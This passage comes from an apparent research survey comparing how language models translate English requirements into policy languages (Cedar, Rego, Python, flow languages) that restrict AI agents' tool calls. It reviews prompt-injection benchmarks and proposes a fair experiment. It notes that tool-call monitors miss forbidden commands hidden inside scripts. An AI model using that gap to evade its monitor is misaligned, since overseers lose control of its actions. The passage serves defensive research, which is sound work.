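But valid Cedar policies are often wrong, as the frontier models' results in RAISE showed. Before training, 36.1% of the larger Qwen model's valid policies met the whole target, compared with 34.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.7% for Claude Opus 5. The comparison isn't fair, because the Qwen model may have produced valid code mainly for the easier requirements. Still, it suggests that once a model knows Cedar's grammar, the hard part is working out what the English permits.

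Spelling out the requirement helps. Zhou and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen model on the rules of a single invented organisation. When they gave it the list of formal checks that its policy had to pass, its score rose from 7.8% to 58.2%, with the same language and schema and no training on that organisation's rules. A user's one-line request does not include such a list.

### Cedar, Rego, Python or a new flow language

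Current models can write valid rules even in a new language if the prompt explains it, so the choice of language depends more on which mistakes go unnoticed than on how familiar the language is. On familiarity alone, Python predicates should be the easiest to write and a new flow language the hardest, with Rego and Cedar in between. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly because many cloud tools already use it, so models' training data probably includes a fair amount of it.

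A wrong name in a Python predicate or a misspelled field in a Rego rule can go unnoticed until the agent is running, whereas Cedar's schema catches misspelled fields before the agent starts. Cedar is therefore probably the safest target for limits that depend only on the current call.

For the refund, Cedar has this advantage only if a developer has prepared the payment history. Python predicates look like the better choice there, because the model can write the search itself and it writes Python well.

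A flow language could be either the easiest or the hardest to translate into. The generator has little left to write if a developer has already labelled the lab file, but otherwise it has to guess which files contain health data, and knowing the syntax won't help. The Data Flow Control tests don't settle this because they include no error counts.

### Why the published figures can't be ranked

| System and language | What the generator received | What counted as success | Result |
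|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCedar, Cedar | Model-written English and a schema | The policy is equivalent to a known one | 89.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in RAISE, Cedar | Model-written English and a schema | The policy passes every solver check | 33.6% |
| Prose2Policy's successor, Rego | Access rules from an existing collection | The code compiles and passes a style check and tests | 50.3% |
| ActPlane, its own language | A project's rule, its files and a language reference | The code compiles | 100% |
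| Sapien, sequences with Python | A user's request and tool descriptions | The policy makes the attack impossible | 93.2% to 95.2% on AgentDojo |
| ToolFence, capabilities | A user's request and tool descriptions | The attack fails | 100% on AgentDojo |

The first two rows concern the same language. AutoCedar's step-by-step method explains only part of the gap, because GPT-6-Luna scored 66.0% on the same test without it. The requirements in RAISE were probably harder. Results within one language can differ this much, so a difference between Cedar and Rego in separate studies is weak evidence about either language.

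The measures also favour different policies. A policy that blocks every call prevents every attack on the tools, and one that allows every call prevents no tasks, but equivalence penalises both. The measure can even change how two models rank. In RAISE, Claude Opus 5 passed an average of 73.1% of each scenario's checks and GPT-6 Astra passed 71.1%, but Astra met the complete target more often.

Attack success also depends on the agent. In *Trident*'s tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence, so even an empty policy would have scored perfectly against them.

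Human approval can change the results just as much. With the same model, an agent under FIDES completed 38.1% of AgentDojo tasks when refusals were final and 84.5% when the experimenters granted every request for approval.

Chance plays a part too. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy warn that repeated runs on the same sentence can produce different Rego.

### The nearest experiments

A second test of ActPlane comes closest to a direct comparison. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, translated the same 38 project rules into text patterns for tool calls, policies for FIDES and rules for ActPlane. Zheng and colleagues then replayed 190 pieces of coding work, some of which broke the rules, and let an agent continue from each. They counted an outcome as correct if the agent corrected a violation or finished permitted work without interference. The rate of correct outcomes was 45.3% with the text patterns, 48.9%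 with FIDES and 75.8% with ActPlane.

Most of this gap has little to do with translation, because many of the violations involved a forbidden command hidden inside a script, where a monitor that checks tool calls can't detect it. The three did about equally well on permitted work and on forbidden calls made openly. Explanations also mattered, since ActPlane's rate fell to 53.7% when the agent received only a generic refusal.

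The test does reveal some of the mistakes the translator makes when writing in ActPlane's language. ActPlane wrongly interfered with permitted work in 18 cases, 17 of them because a rule was too broad. In 28 other cases, a violation went uncorrected. After receiving feedback on what had gone wrong, the translator revised each rule once, which fixed 26 of the 28.

Nobody seems to have translated the same user requests into several policy languages and scored the resulting policies. Tiffany and colleagues started from the same user requests when they compared Sapien with a tool list, but they didn't score the translations themselves.

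### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test could use 400 real requests to a single assistant with a fixed set of tools. For each request, experts would write several sequences of tool calls with their results and mark each sequence as permitted or forbidden. They would do this before seeing any policy, so that no policy language influenced their answers. They would also write the best policy they could in each language.

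The same model would then translate each request into every language. For each language, it would receive the same facts, including the date, the address book and the format of tool results, as well as a reference for that language and examples of similar length. It would also get the same number of attempts in each language, and repeating the runs several times would show how much the output varies.

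Ordinary code could run each policy on the marked sequences without an agent. Let *d*(*P*) be the share of sequences that policy *P* judges wrongly. For an expert's policy *E* and the model's policy *M* in the same language,

*d*(*M*) = *d*(*E*) + [*d*(*M*) − *d*(*E*)].

The first term measures what the language can't express, and the bracket measures what the translation loses. The researchers should report wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked sequences separately, because a stolen payment and an unnecessary refusal harm the user to different degrees.

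Two variations would separate the possible causes. In one, the model would write Cedar's rules in Python-like notation. If it made fewer mistakes, unfamiliar syntax would be the cause. In the other, a developer would supply the labels for the flow language, which would show how many of the model's errors in that language come from missing facts.

With 400 requests, the test could detect fairly small differences between languages. Suppose the researchers count a translation as correct only if it classifies every sequence for that request correctly, and that for a fifth of the requests, the translation is correct in one of two languages but not the other. The standard error of the difference between the languages' success rates would then be about √(0.2/400), or 2.2 percentage points, so the test would probably detect a real gap of five points.
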